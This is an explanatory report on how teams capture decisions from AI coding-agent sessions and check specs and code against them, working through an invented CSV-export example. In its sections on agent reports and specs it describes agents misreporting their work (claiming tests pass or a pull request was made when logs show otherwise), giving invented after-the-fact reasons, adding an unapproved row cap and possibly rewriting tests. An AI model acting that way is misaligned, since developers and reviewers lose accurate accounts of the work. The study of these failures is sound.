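This message preserves the reason for the reversal but is less clear about who decided what. Our developer rejected the version without cancelled orders, and the agent argued against a direct download, but the message puts both under the same label. None of Lore's standard trailers records whether the user approved a choice, though teams can easily add their own trailer for this.

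The billing exclusion is harder to find because the commit changes only the export's files. An agent working on the export would find the constraint in those files' history, but an agent that started from the billing module's history would not.

Stetsenko says that implementation decisions, such as how one function handles errors, are "far more numerous" than architectural ones. He gives no figures, but the claim is plausible. Wu found several unstated choices in even very short programs and considers such choices too numerous for people to document in ADRs by hand. By comparison, open-source projects that use ADRs have about six each. Many of Wu's choices are too minor to be worth recording, so the comparison is better evidence that implementation decisions are numerous than that they should all be written down.

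Nobody has yet reported a test of whether Lore helps. Stetsenko suggests giving the same project to two teams for six months, one using Lore and the other ordinary commit messages. The measures would include how often agents succeed and how often they propose something the team has already rejected. The last measure is a good one, but with only two teams it would be hard to separate the effect of Lore from differences between the people on them.

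### Whether a commit message can go stale

Stetsenko's main argument against separate files is that people have to update them by hand and often don't. He argues that a Lore entry can't get out of sync with the code it describes, because Git stores the message and the change as one permanent object.

The commit message remains an accurate record of why the developer made that change at that time, even if the code later changes. But a colleague usually wants to know what applies now. When our developer switches to a direct download three months later, the old message still lists that option as rejected, which is now misleading.

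An agent that reads the whole history could tell from the dates that the newer commit takes precedence. If it reads only the older message, perhaps because that commit was the last to change the line it is editing, it may conclude that the team has ruled out direct downloads, and then restore the background job.

The new commit can refer to the old one with a "Related" trailer, but the old one can't refer to the new one. Git calculates each commit's identifier from its contents, including the message, so editing the old message would create a different commit and change the identifiers of those that follow it. That is disruptive once other people have copies. The same correction takes one line in ADR 4. Lore does include a command for finding constraints that may be out of date, so Stetsenko evidently expects some entries to stop applying.

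A commit message also depends on there being a change to commit. If our developer decides that the shop should never export customers' addresses, the agent has nothing to change, so the decision has no natural place in the history. An ADR can record such a decision without a code change.

### Keeping the whole conversation

With both ADRs and Lore, somebody has to choose what to write down. Session logging tools such as Entire, the tool behind the SWE-chat dataset, avoid this by saving everything. Another tool, git-ai, links every line that an agent wrote to the agent, the model and the original conversation, according to Stetsenko.

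Agent Trace is a proposed common format for such links. Cognition, a company that develops coding agents, lists Cursor, Cloudflare, Vercel and git-ai among the format's supporters in its post *Agent Trace* (2026). A trace links a range of lines in a file to the web address of the conversation that produced them. The conversation is stored elsewhere because it may be too long for the trace.

This could help a reviewer who wonders about the number 10,000 in the export code. She would follow the link from that line, find the agent's edit, and see that our developer never mentioned a limit. She would learn this from an ADR or a Lore message only if somebody had already noticed the limit and written about it.

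The main advantage of keeping every transcript is that no decision is left out by mistake. If an extracted specification is missing requirements, as SessionFarmer's was, the team can go back to the transcripts for the rest, perhaps with a better model. It can also settle arguments about what "fine" referred to. However, the links to the transcripts start only from lines an agent wrote. Nobody changed the billing module, so it has no new lines linking to the instruction to leave it alone.

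Transcripts are also long. Stetsenko contrasts the thousands of tokens in a conversation about one feature with the dozen or so trailers that could hold its decisions. Writing an ADR takes work, while saving a transcript takes almost no effort but leaves every reader to search it. Grudin noticed the same problem with recorded voice messages, which are quick to record but slow to listen to because the listener can't skim them.

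Conversations can include customer records, passwords and careless remarks about colleagues. Cognition says storing the conversation elsewhere helps keep private information out of the trace, but somebody still has to control access to it. The link doesn't work for reviewers without permission, or for anyone after the provider deletes the conversation.

For a specification, the main drawback of a transcript is that it doesn't list which decisions are still in force. Our developer, for example, switched the export to a direct download in a later session, and the first transcript has no pointer to that change. A colleague who read the whole first transcript would believe that the export still runs in the background.

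Cognition predicts that agents will waste less time and perform better when they can open the conversation behind a piece of code. It bases this on gains reported in a different situation, where models could reuse their earlier reasoning and tool calls. The company has an interest in the format and hasn't published a test of it.

A team can use more than one of these. An ADR can cite the transcript messages that settled the decision, so that most readers need only the ADR and anyone who doubts it can check the source. Lore commit messages can cover smaller choices that don't deserve a file. The team still has to keep the record of what is currently in force somewhere that people can edit.

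| | ADR | Lore commit message | Saved transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granularity | One important decision per file | The choices behind one commit | Every message, including ideas that nobody adopted |
| Effort | About a page to write, or to check if an agent drafts it | A few lines to check at each commit | Almost none to save, but a lot to read |
| Supersession | The old record links to its replacement, if somebody updates it | A new message can cite the old one, but the old one can't point forward | None; the reader has to compare messages and sessions |
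| Readability for a reviewer | Good, with the reason and status on one page | Good for a single change, harder for the current state of the project | Poor as an overview, but useful for checking where an entry came from |

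## Keeping a living specification up to date from the conversation

A colleague who has only ADRs and commit messages would have to read them all to work out how the CSV export should behave today. With a living specification she wouldn't have to, but only if somebody updates it whenever the developer makes a different decision. An agent can rewrite the code after a chat message without updating the spec.

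OpenSpec, Kiro and GitHub Spec Kit, three of the most widely used tools for spec-driven development, each have a different place for edits to the specification.

### How a chat decision enters OpenSpec

OpenSpec's *Concepts* describes separate folders for current behaviour and proposed changes. The first folder contains the main specs, each covering a capability, which is an area of the system's behaviour such as order exports. The second has a subfolder for each change, with a proposal, a design, a task list and "delta specs", which list only the requirements that the change adds, modifies or removes.

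When the work is finished, the user archives the change, which merges the delta into the main spec. Added requirements go at the end, modified ones replace their earlier versions, and removed ones are deleted. The change's subfolder moves to an archive, with the date in front of its name. The main specs are a living specification, and the archived subfolders are change records.

If our developer used OpenSpec, her export would be one change. Her instruction about cancelled orders would go in the delta spec, and the billing exclusion would go in the proposal's list of things that are out of scope. That suits a limit on a single change, because archiving merges only the delta. The exclusion stays in the archived proposal and doesn't become a permanent rule. The background job is harder to place. OpenSpec advises leaving out of the spec anything that could change without altering visible behaviour.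 Staff would notice whether they have to come back for their file, so that belongs in the spec, and how the job runs belongs in the design.

A decision made partway through a session is recorded when somebody edits the files of the open change. OpenSpec's *Editing & Iterating on a Change* explains that users can edit the files themselves or tell the agent what to revise. The agent reads the current files when it resumes work, so the edit also affects the code it writes next. According to that guide, users don't need a separate command for updates, but OpenSpec's *Glossary* now lists one, and it is part of the default installation. According to Tessl's *openspec-update-change*, a copy of the command's instructions, users can call it to "fold new decisions into" a plan, and it never edits code.

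Suppose our developer asks for cancelled orders to be included and marked, but the agent changes only the code and nobody edits the delta spec. The delta spec still excludes cancelled orders, so when she archives the change, the main spec gains a requirement that the code already contradicts.

OpenSpec warns users about this and tells them to make the specs match the code before archiving. Its verify command compares the change's files with the code and lists the differences, but it doesn't block anything, and the default installation doesn't include it. The validate command doesn't help here because it looks for structural problems, and a false requirement can be well formed.

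She might also never archive the change, in which case the main spec would contain nothing about the export, although the software has one. For this case OpenSpec has a sync command, which merges a delta without closing the change. In version 1.2.0, the agent does this merge by editing the main specs directly, so it can, for instance, add one example without copying the whole requirement. That is convenient, but it gives a model another chance to reword what the developer approved. Before merging, she can run a command that compares each modified requirement with the version in the main spec.

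### The cancelled-orders clause before and after

Here is the clause on either side of the reversal, with the source and status that a later reader would need.

| | Before the reversal | After the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Clause | The order export leaves out cancelled orders. | The order export includes cancelled orders and marks them. |
| Check | Export one cancelled order; the file doesn't contain it. | Export one cancelled order; the file contains it, with a mark. |
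| Source | Developer's instruction | Developer's later instruction, after the first export disagreed with the accounts |
| Status | Approved | Approved; replaces "leaves out cancelled orders" |

In the invented session, she changes her mind while the OpenSpec change is still open. The agent overwrites the clause in the delta spec, so the archive contains only the final version. The earlier version remains in version control if somebody committed the file before the overwrite, and otherwise only in the chat. To keep the reason for the reversal, she or the agent has to write it in the proposal or the design.

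If she had archived the export the day before, the reversal would need a second change. Its delta spec could look like this:

```
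## MODIFIED Requirements

### Requirement: Cancelled orders in the export
The order export SHALL include cancelled orders and mark them.
(Previously: left out cancelled orders)

#### Scenario: An export that covers a cancelled order
- GIVEN an order that the customer has cancelled
- WHEN a member of staff exports that day's orders
- THEN the file contains the order
- AND the order carries a mark

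Source: developer's instruction after comparing totals with the accounts
Status: approved
```

The last two lines are additions, since OpenSpec's examples have no place for source or status. After archiving, the main spec contains only the new clause. Both subfolders are in the archive, and their dates show which came later. This preserves more than the first case but less than an ADR would, because the older subfolder has no note pointing to its replacement.

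### Kiro and Spec Kit

*Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon University and Google, 2026) compares what the documentation of several tools prescribes, as part of a larger study of how developers use specifications.

Amazon's Kiro keeps a requirements document, a design and a task list for each feature. The user approves the work between phases, and the team revises the same spec as the requirements change. A decision that our developer makes while the agent is drafting the requirements can go in before she approves them. Her reversal comes later, after she has seen an export, so the document keeps the old rule unless somebody reopens it and makes the change. That edit replaces the old wording, and a reader who wants the history has to look in version control.

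Spec Kit starts a new numbered directory for each change request. Its clarify step writes the user's answers into the spec before planning, but a decision made during implementation has to be added in another edit. Afterwards, the team chooses whether to revise the spec as a living specification or leave it as a change record. Agarwal and colleagues note that Spec Kit documented this choice only in June 2026.

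A team that has never discussed the choice may misread its own specs. Suppose our developer later switches to a direct download and Spec Kit creates a second spec for that request. The first spec still describes a background job. A colleague who knows the specs are change records will look for a newer one, but someone who assumes they are living specifications will think the first is current.

| Tool | Where a decision made during implementation goes | If nobody puts it there |
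|---|---|---|
| OpenSpec | The delta spec of the open change | Archiving merges the old clause into the main spec |
| Kiro | The feature's requirements document | The document keeps the old clause |
| Spec Kit | The spec for the current request, or a new one | The old spec stays as it was, and its standing depends on the team |

Another way to reduce such omissions is to make editing the spec a recognised step of the work. Microsoft's *Spec Amendment During Implementation* describes a framework that treats a spec written in advance as a hypothesis and a conflict with the implementation as an expected event with its own procedure. Somebody still has to notice the conflict, and our developer would be unlikely to think of "include them, but mark them" as an amendment to a document.

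### Entries that a new decision contradicts

The cancelled-orders clause is easy to update because one old entry corresponds to one new one, but the tool still has to match them. OpenSpec matches a modified requirement to the one in the main spec by title, and the titles must be identical. If they differ only in capitals or spacing, OpenSpec shows a warning when the user asks to see the differences.

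The agent could also file the reversal as an addition, with a title such as "Marking of cancelled orders". OpenSpec would then append it, and the main spec would require the export both to leave out cancelled orders and to mark them. Two changes that modify different requirements don't overwrite each other's text, but the requirements can still contradict each other. OpenSpec's promise that such changes can edit the same spec without conflict therefore holds only for the text.

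Finding such contradictions requires comparing what the entries mean. An agent could collect the existing entries on the same subject as the new decision, check whether the software could satisfy both the decision and each entry, and show the developer the pairs that seem incompatible. Collecting the right entries is the harder part. A search for "cancelled" would find the old clause about cancelled orders, but no such keyword links a switch to direct downloads with the entry about emailing staff. A broader search would find more of these entries but would also raise more false alarms, as happened with the models that looked for dependent ADRs.

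The agent also shouldn't resolve the contradiction by keeping the newer entry. If our developer says "include the cancelled ones" while preparing figures for an auditor, she may want an exception for one file or a new rule for every export, and only she can tell the agent which she meant.

These connections multiply as a project grows. One developer interviewed by Agarwal and colleagues said that a small change "might be related to 10 other features". The researchers expect agents to worsen the problem by producing more specifications in less time, which leaves more places where an outdated statement could remain.

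### Letting the agent propose the edit

In agent write-back, the agent drafts the change to the specification and a person confirms it. The agent can start from a decision, for example by proposing a new clause as soon as our developer reverses her instruction. It can also start from the code, by comparing what the software does with what the spec contains. Agarwal's team recommends that tools do both, drafting updates from tickets, prompts and code changes for a person to confirm.

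Apache Magpie's *Spec-driven development* describes a working example that starts from the code. Magpie is an open-source framework that its developers can maintain with a loop of agent runs. Each run begins with an empty context and a fixed prompt, so anything that must carry over between runs is stored in files.

The loop has four commands. "Plan" compares the specs with the code and lists the missing work. "Build" implements the most important item on its own branch, which others can review. "Update" looks for functionality that is in the code but not in the specs. "Consolidate" shortens the plan when it becomes too long.

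People also contribute to Magpie without using the loop, which leaves the specs out of date. The update command fixes this by inventorying the project's skills, tools and modes, comparing the inventory with the specs, and correcting or extending the specs. It may edit only the spec directory. The agent commits the changes to a single branch for review on the maintainer's own machine. It never uploads the branch, but prints the commands for publishing it, which a person has to run. Maintainers can start an update after merging a batch of contributions, or have it run on a schedule.

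When the specs and the code disagree, the command a maintainer happens to run determines which one changes, because "plan" treats the specs as correct and "update" treats the code as correct. If an agent had built our developer's export without marking cancelled orders, "plan" should list the mark as missing work. "Update" might instead remove the mark from the spec, making the agent's omission the official requirement. The only safeguard is the maintainer who reviews the branch, and comparing the proposed text with the code would not reveal the error, since the two would match.

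Updating the specification from the code records what the agent built, which may not be what the user decided. For the CSV session, an accurate update would list the export, the background job, the marked cancelled orders and the 10,000-row cap, without distinguishing the cap from the other three. It would omit the billing exclusion, the reason for the reversal and the direct download that the agent argued against, since none of these is in the code.

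It would at least show our developer the cap, perhaps for the first time. An agent that updates the specification from code should therefore present such clauses as open questions, because she is more likely to skim past a finished requirement.

### What the Spec Growth Engine blocks

OpenSpec's verify command and Magpie's update run only if somebody remembers to run them or schedules them. *The Spec Growth Engine* (Grabowski, 2026) proposes to stop developers from merging code while it doesn't match the specification. Each part of the system has a spec with a "contract", which lists what the other parts can rely on, and a declaration of which other parts it uses. A program builds one map of the system from these declarations and another from the code's imports, the lines in which one file loads another, and then compares the two.

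Four kinds of mismatch block the merge:

- a source file that belongs to no spec
- code that uses another part without declaring it
- code that reaches into another part's internal files
- a dependency on a part that has no contract

The program only gives a warning when promised behaviour has no test, but it would block the merge if the export's code began importing the billing module without a declaration. Comparing imports with declarations would not reveal that the export's contract still excluded cancelled orders after the agent had started including them, because no import would have changed. Grabowski's claim that the design turns drift into "a structural impossibility" is reasonable for the structure of the code, but our developer's reversal changed only the code's behaviour.

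A companion paper, *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (Grabowski, 2026), describes a stricter version for behaviour. A part can reach the status "verified" only if the engine has recorded passing tests for its acceptance criteria, and any later change to the part invalidates that evidence. If our developer's first instruction had come with a test that cancelled orders are absent from the file, that test would have failed after the reversal, and somebody would have had to find out why. The protection depends on the quality of the tests, though, and the agent that changes the code may also rewrite the test.

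The agent edits the spec in the same commit as the code. The engine classifies the edit by how much it could break, using fixed rules and no language model. If the agent rewords or removes a promise that another part relies on, the edit stays pending until a person accepts it. Until then, neither that part nor the ones that rely on it can become verified. The reviewer sees the old and new wording together with a list of the parts affected. This also detects some conflicts, but only through declared links, so it can't find a contradiction between two parts that nobody has linked.

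Other edits need less approval. When an agent changes only a component's acceptance criteria, the engine accepts the edit automatically if the checks pass, and displays it afterwards. An agent could add "the export stops at 10,000 rows" as a criterion and write a test for it, and the cap would enter the spec without our developer's approval. She would have to find it in the report of accepted changes. This rule is sensible for someone who mainly worries about one part of a system breaking another, but too lenient for someone who wants to know which requirements came from the user.

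Grabowski developed and tested the engine in agent runs on small tasks. It is not known how well the engine would work on a large codebase that several people change every day.

### How developers keep specifications in practice

Agarwal and colleagues studied whether developers follow the workflows that tool makers prescribe. Between May and September 2026, they interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built and released a tool for spec-driven development. They also analysed 99 Reddit posts and comments and 266 public repositories.

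The repositories came from a much larger collection, with more than 470,000 spec files. To exclude homework and abandoned experiments, the researchers kept only repositories with at least ten GitHub stars, a recognised open-source licence and at least ten commits that changed a spec. OpenSpec accounts for 78.4% of the remaining spec files, so the repository figures mostly describe how people use that one tool.

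The interviewees had three ways of treating a spec once the agent had implemented it. The paper lists the people who described each practice, which makes it possible to count them:

| Practice | Tool makers | Tool users |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a living specification and revise it | 5 | 5 |
| Keep every spec as a record of its change | 2 | 4 |
| Discard the spec | 1 | 2 |

Two users don't appear under any of the three. The sample is small, and its members were keen enough on the subject to volunteer, so the table can't show how common each practice is. It does suggest that users follow the tool makers' preference for living specifications less consistently than the makers do.

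In the sample, 81.5% of spec files have a single recorded commit, but developers may have revised some of them more than once. The commit histories that the researchers retrieved omit commits made before a file was moved, and OpenSpec moves the specs of every completed change to the archive. A delta spec that our developer had revised five times would therefore appear to have one commit. Some teams also combine several commits into one before merging, which hides revisions too.

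The share varies a great deal with the purpose of the file:

| OpenSpec file | Share with a single recorded commit |
|---|---|
| Specs in archived changes | 95.4% |
| Specs in open changes | 84.2% |
| Main specs, one for each capability | 47.4% |

Archived records should stay unchanged, so the 95.4% figure for them is not a concern, even apart from the moves. The main specs are the ones developers should revise, and more than half of them have at least two commits.

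The number of commits to a spec doesn't measure its decay. A spec with one commit is still correct if the behaviour it describes hasn't changed, and one with ten may be wrong if they only fixed spelling. As Agarwal's team points out, measuring decay would require checking whether the behaviour changed while the text didn't. The interviews are better evidence that decay happens. Seven participants described specs going stale as the code changed, and eight described agents departing from a spec during implementation. One of the seven said, "the code part will be mutated, and the spec will be left alone."

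The OpenSpec repositories in the sample contain 19,067 archived change specs and 6,644 main specs, a ratio of almost three to one. Every finished change adds to the archive, while the main spec for a capability remains a single file however often somebody revises it, so the ratio doesn't mean that the owners prefer history to current intent. The gap should widen as a project gets older.

Agents drafted most of the archived records, and according to Agarwal and colleagues, most of them describe what changed but not why. An archived change for our developer's reversal might well include the new rule about cancelled orders without mentioning the accounts.

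### Whether to keep specifications at all

Some developers conclude that a spec should be thrown away once the code exists. One Reddit user in the study complains that every framework for spec-driven development ends in "spec rot". An agent that finds no spec will at least look at the code, while one that finds an outdated spec may follow it. Because specs so often go out of date, one interviewee had moved the system's description into a document in each folder.

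Archives have a similar problem. Agents usually see whatever is in the project's current files, so a large archive makes them more likely to pick up a rule that no longer applies. In our developer's project, a search for "cancelled orders" could return the archived rule before the current one. A Reddit user wrote that as a project grows, "the documentation drifts, context balloons, and token costs climb."

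The extra tokens and time are another argument against elaborate specifications. One team reported on Reddit that its runs with specs typically used two to three times as many tokens as direct prompting and took about twice as long. After several months, the team couldn't prove that the code was any better. This is one team's account, and it covers the whole workflow, including planning, so keeping a finished spec up to date probably takes far fewer tokens and much less time. Most of the other tool users in the study also mentioned token costs, and one estimated that planning took 80% of the tokens. The savings participants reported came from avoiding rework later.

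Developers who keep their specs value them mainly as a memory for agents. One tool maker said that without persistent context an agent starts "from zero every time". Most participants found that specs made agents more reliable, though they couldn't separate this effect from improvements in the models over the same period. A living specification can also record information that the code can't, such as permanent exclusions.

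The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the interviewees who discarded their specs still kept some record of the design in an issue tracker, documents in the project's folders or acceptance tests. A test for the mark on cancelled orders would preserve our developer's current rule, but not her reason for it or the fact that she approved it.

Much of the disagreement may be about what people put in their specs. Agarwal and colleagues had a language model judge 1,000 documents from the repositories and estimated from the results that 77.6% of specs contain implementation detail. Three quarters of those specs name details like classes, file paths or library versions. A developer who renames a class makes such a spec wrong without changing any decision, so these details are likely to go stale first. The researchers recommend keeping the intended behaviour in the living specification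 and marking the implementation detail as belonging to one change.

Our developer could follow that advice by keeping her clauses about what the export does in the main spec and leaving the plan for the background job in the archived change. To stop agents from reading old rules as current, her team could tell them to use only the main specs unless somebody asks about the history. Deleting the archive and relying on version control would be more reliable, but colleagues would have to search old commits for the reason behind the reversal, which developers seldom do.

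## Checking the captured record and reviewing work against it

A specification can match the code of the CSV export exactly and still misstate what our developer decided. Checking it therefore means comparing the record with the conversation, and the finished work with the record. The second comparison can't correct an error missed in the first, because a reviewer who trusts a false entry will ask for code that follows it.

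### Testing the record for coverage and fidelity

Suppose an agent drafts a record at the end of the invented session, and the draft has these faults:

| Draft entry | Fault | Test that finds it |
|---|---|---|
| The administration pages offer a CSV export of orders. | None | |
| All exports run as background jobs. | She approved this for the order export only | Opening the cited turns |
| The export leaves out cancelled orders. | She reversed this later | A second reader |
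| The export stops at 10,000 rows. | She never saw the cap | Asking for a cited turn |
| No entry | The billing exclusion is missing | A second reader |

Only the first of the four entries passes the fidelity check. Coverage is one half if the overly broad entry about background jobs counts, and one quarter if it doesn't. A team that wants to compare its records over time has to decide how to count partial matches like this one.

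The first test requires every entry to cite the turns that settled it, which rules out the row cap. The entry about "all exports" cites the agent's proposal and her "fine", and anyone who opens the proposal will see that it concerned one export. But this test checks only existing entries, so it can't find a decision that has no entry.

A second reader works in the other direction, going through the conversation from beginning to end, listing the decisions still in force, and only then looking for each one in the record. Someone who reads the record first may look only for what is already there. The second reader can be a model, since even a small model was able to list most of the constraints in the compaction study by Wang and colleagues.

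The third test is the user's approval. Our developer is more likely to read five changed lines than a whole specification, so the agent should show her the changes since her last approval, with the old wording beside the new. Agarwal and colleagues similarly recommend that tools display revised acceptance criteria as diffs. One tool maker they interviewed said of an agent's output, "a thousand lines of changes in one operation, I'm not reading it."

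Only she can say whether the billing exclusion was meant to be permanent. But engineers in SessionFarmer's audit accepted every written task they assessed, which suggests that approval is a poor way to find omissions. Anything the second reader finds should therefore appear on her list as a question, such as "You asked the agent not to touch billing. Should the record include this?"

### What agents leave out of their own reports

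These tests are still needed if the record is built from the message an agent writes when it finishes. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined how much of an agent's work such messages report. It compared the agent's stated plan, the log of its tool calls and its final message, using the first release of SWE-chat, with 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls. The harness writes the log, so the agent can't reword it.

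A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, divided the final messages into 20,641 claims. If a claim named a file or command, a program matched it to the first log entry containing that name. Another model call handled most of the remaining claims. Each claim could match at most one action.

Across the 5,115 sessions with both a log and a usable report, the reports mentioned an average of 9.4% of the agent's actions. When a model used only the report to reconstruct which types of action the agent had taken, its average F1 score was 0.20. Reports were only about 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where the developer later changed the agent's code. Incomplete reports are therefore normal, and they are only a weak sign that the developer will change the code.

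A figure as low as 9.4% is expected, because the median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims, so a typical report couldn't have matched more than about 7% of the actions under this method. A report also doesn't need to mention every file the agent opened. But the figure may overstate how well reports capture decisions, since "I created the export job" would count as a reference to the edit that added the row cap, although it doesn't mention the cap.

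Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether the reports resembled the plan or the work. They reduced the records of all three to sequences of broad action types, such as reading, writing and running commands, and compared how well the report's sequence fitted inside each of the other two. In the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median report fitted both equally well. But the further the agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan (rank correlation 0.55). Adjusting for the length of the three records barely changed the correlation.

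The result is a reason to be careful with a record written from the closing message, though with so few claims per report and such broad categories, it doesn't prove that any particular statement was false. If our developer's agent had planned to email staff when the file was ready and then dropped the idea, the report might still list the email feature.

The examples are easier to interpret than the averages. One agent reported "All tests pass", but its log contained only reads and text searches of the test files. Another claimed to have created a pull request (a proposed change for others to review before merging), but it had only inspected an existing test run. By contrast, when an agent said it had posted a review comment, the log contained the command that did so.

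The study doesn't establish how common false claims are, because the model that judged them was unreliable. On 99 claims that the researchers also judged by hand, the model found support in the log for 67%, while the hand check found support for only 36%. The two sets of judgments matched on 56% of the claims, little better than chance for a yes-or-no question. The researchers reported this failure and drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. A team that asks a model whether each entry in its specification has support in the conversation could have the same problem, so it should check a sample of the verdicts by hand before relying on them.

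### Reasons written after the fact

A record of what the agent did can be compared with a log, but there is usually no log of its reasons. A language model produces an explanation the same way it produces code, by continuing the text in front of it. If our developer asks why the export stops at 10,000 rows, the agent may answer that a limit keeps memory use low. That is a common reason for such limits, so the model is likely to give it whether or not memory affected the original choice.

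The transcript seldom settles the question. Some harnesses save part of the model's intermediate reasoning, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found saved reasoning in only 670 of the SWE-chat sessions, and half of the saved passages were 40 characters or shorter.

*The Missing Layer in Agent Code Review*, a blog post by a former Amazon Web Services engineer, proposes attaching a "decision trace" to every commit. The trace would list the goal, the decisions and their alternatives, the agent's assumptions, and the developer's corrections. For now, the engineer suggests having a model summarise the session at commit time, but acknowledges that an agent explaining itself afterwards can "confabulate or sanitize". The engineer thinks it would be better to save these details during the session and assemble the trace from them, but most coding agents can't do this yet.

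The proposed template might make agents more likely to invent reasons, because it asks for a rationale beside every decision. An agent filling it in has to write a reason for the row cap, even if nobody gave one. A safer format would require a citation for the reason as well as the decision, and allow "no reason stated".

For the background job, the record could then cite the agent's warning that the browser might have to wait. Our developer read that warning before she typed "fine", so it accurately records what she agreed to, though even a reason given at the time may not describe what happened inside the model.

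### Two errors of specification-only review

Once the record is approved, a reviewer can check the work against it. A reviewer who sees only the specification and the code will repeat any mistake that the earlier tests missed, and the mistake can lead to either of two errors.

The first is to reject a change the user agreed to, such as the marked cancelled orders, because nobody updated the spec. If a person handles the reviewer's report, the developer will probably see it and correct the spec. If another agent fixes whatever the reviewer reports, it may remove the orders again, and the developer will find out only when the totals stop matching the accounts.

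The second is to pass work that breaks an instruction nobody recorded. Suppose the agent notices that the billing module already calculates order totals and moves that calculation into a shared file so the export can use it too. The export works and the tests pass. A reviewer might even praise the agent for avoiding duplicate code, because nothing in the specification puts billing off limits.

Somebody may discover a wrong rejection in the conversation that follows it, but a wrong approval ends the review. Exclusions are among the instructions that compaction summaries drop most often, and reviewers are least likely to notice when an exclusion is missing.

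Yet an exclusion can be one of the easiest entries to check once somebody has written it down. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich accepted an agent's claim that it had left something unchanged if no logged action touched that thing. A reviewer can check an exclusion the same way, using the list of files in a commit. If the spec includes "This change must not modify the billing module" and the list contains a billing file, the reviewer can object without understanding the code.

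Some automated reviews don't compare the work with the user's intent. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) describes a set-up with four reviewing agents and a fifth that fixes what they find. None of the four checks the code against the intent stated in the pull request's description, on the grounds that the fixing agent couldn't add missing functionality without specifying it first. Instead, the fixing agent receives the stated intent so that its edits don't contradict it. This could prevent the first error if the description mentions the marked cancelled orders, but none of the agents checks for the second.

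### The transcript or the approved record

Giving the reviewer the whole conversation would supply the reversal and the remark about billing, which seems to solve both problems, but it would also supply the agent's arguments for everything it did. A reviewer who has just read why the shared calculation is a good idea may be less inclined to question it. The conversation's length is also a problem, because a reviewer can stop reading at an instruction that no longer applies.

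An approved record is short and leaves out most of this persuasion. Its weakness is that the reviewer inherits every gap in it.

| | Transcript | Approved record only |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed change missing from the record | The reviewer can find it | The reviewer may reject correct work |
| Exclusion missing from the record | The reviewer can find it | The reviewer has no reason to object |
| The agent's reasons for its choices | The reviewer reads them all | The reviewer reads only those the user approved |
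| Work for the reviewer | Deciding what still applies | Checking each entry |

Research on automated review offers arguments for and against showing the reviewing model a pull request's description. *LAURA* (2025) argues for including the title and description because they usually state a change's purpose, scope and reasons. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026), a study of models that look for security flaws, says that removing the description would remove useful context along with some of the wording that can mislead the model. It suggests hiding the description when the model judges security and showing it when the model judges whether the code does what the author intended, but the researchers didn't test this.

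### Experiments with and without the conversation

No published experiment seems to give some reviewers the conversation and others only the approved decisions, then count the broken decisions each group finds. Studies of what a reviewer should see often vary something else. *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026), for example, varies how much surrounding code the model receives.

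The closest experiment is in *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 short pieces of work in Korean, a third of them Python code and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts. The same model then planted 150 errors, five in each piece, and reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions.

| What the reviewing model could see | F1 score |
|---|---|
| The work alone, in a new session | 28.6% |
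| The whole conversation, in the same session | 27.1% |
| The work and the original request, in a new session | 23.8% |
| The whole conversation and its own first review | 21.7% |

Only the gap between the first and last rows was statistically significant. If a team wants a second review, these results favour running it in a new session rather than the same one. They don't show that a reviewer without access to the conversation does better than one with it.

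Song originally reported that the new session beat all three alternatives, but withdrew most of that claim after an audit. In one run of the same-session reviews, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the result files, so Song could not confirm that the model had written them. Without that run, two of the three advantages were no longer significant. The reviews from the new sessions were also in English, while those from the old ones were in Korean.

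In a follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), three models from other companies reviewed the same work with and without the original request. When the request was hidden, GPT-5.4's score fell by 0.2 percentage points, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose by 2.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 3.0. Song didn't test whether these differences were statistically significant, and Flash's gain falls to 0.9 points if failed sessions count as reviews that found nothing.

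Reviewers still need to know what the user wanted. They can recognise some errors without reading any conversation, such as the planted error that made a function count Saturdays as working days. But an export can be good code whether it includes cancelled orders or leaves them out, and only our developer's decision makes one version wrong. Neither of Song's experiments measures how well a reviewer finds errors that depend on such a decision.

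The follow-up is more helpful for choosing a second reviewer. Two reviews by Claude in new sessions found 64 of the 150 errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85. A different model therefore seems to find some errors the first one misses, though the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer. The mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4.

Until somebody runs the missing experiment, dividing the work is sensible. The reader who checks the record needs the transcript, because the record should match it. The reviewer who checks the code starts with only the approved record and opens the cited turns if the code and the record disagree. This keeps most of the agent's arguments away from the reviewer, but it works only if somebody has actually checked the record against the transcript.

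A reviewer can also ask the author questions. *Code Review is a Conversation* (2026) argues that review assistants should do this, record the reasons the author gives, and pass decisions they can't judge to a person. The paper presents a vision and reports no results. For the CSV export, the reviewer could ask, "The spec leaves out cancelled orders, but the code marks them. Which is right?" This would prevent the wrong rejection, but asking wouldn't help with billing unless the reviewer had some reason to ask about it.

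### Who reads specifications

All of this assumes that somebody reads the specification. In the interviews by Agarwal and colleagues, most people who used spec-driven tools read their specs only in part or left the review mainly to other agents. The paper lists which participants described each habit:

| How they reviewed specs | Tool users | Tool makers |
|---|---|---|
| Read every spec in full | 3 | 4 |
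| Read partially or skimmed | 6 | 1 |
| Left the review mainly to agents | 4 | 1 |
| Not recorded | 0 | 2 |

Those who read everything typically worked in organisations where several people reviewed specs together. In one, a technical lead approved each spec, and in another, several colleagues each took a section. The difference may therefore depend more on the workplace than on whether someone makes or uses the tools.

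Public repositories contain little evidence that a second person reads the specs. In the 266 repositories studied, 98.3% of spec files with a recorded history have a single author. Bots wrote 68.5% of the 1,731 comments attached to particular lines of a spec. People wrote the other 545, mostly as replies in threads that somebody else had started. Only 112 of the 545 opened a thread, and those came from 31 repositories.

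These figures can't measure how closely anyone read the files, because reading leaves no trace in a repository. Teams may also discuss a spec in a meeting, a chat channel or an issue tracker. Some projects commit specs directly to a branch without a pull request, so reviewers have no obvious place to comment on a line. The share of comments by bots doesn't indicate whether those comments were useful or whether a person acted on them.

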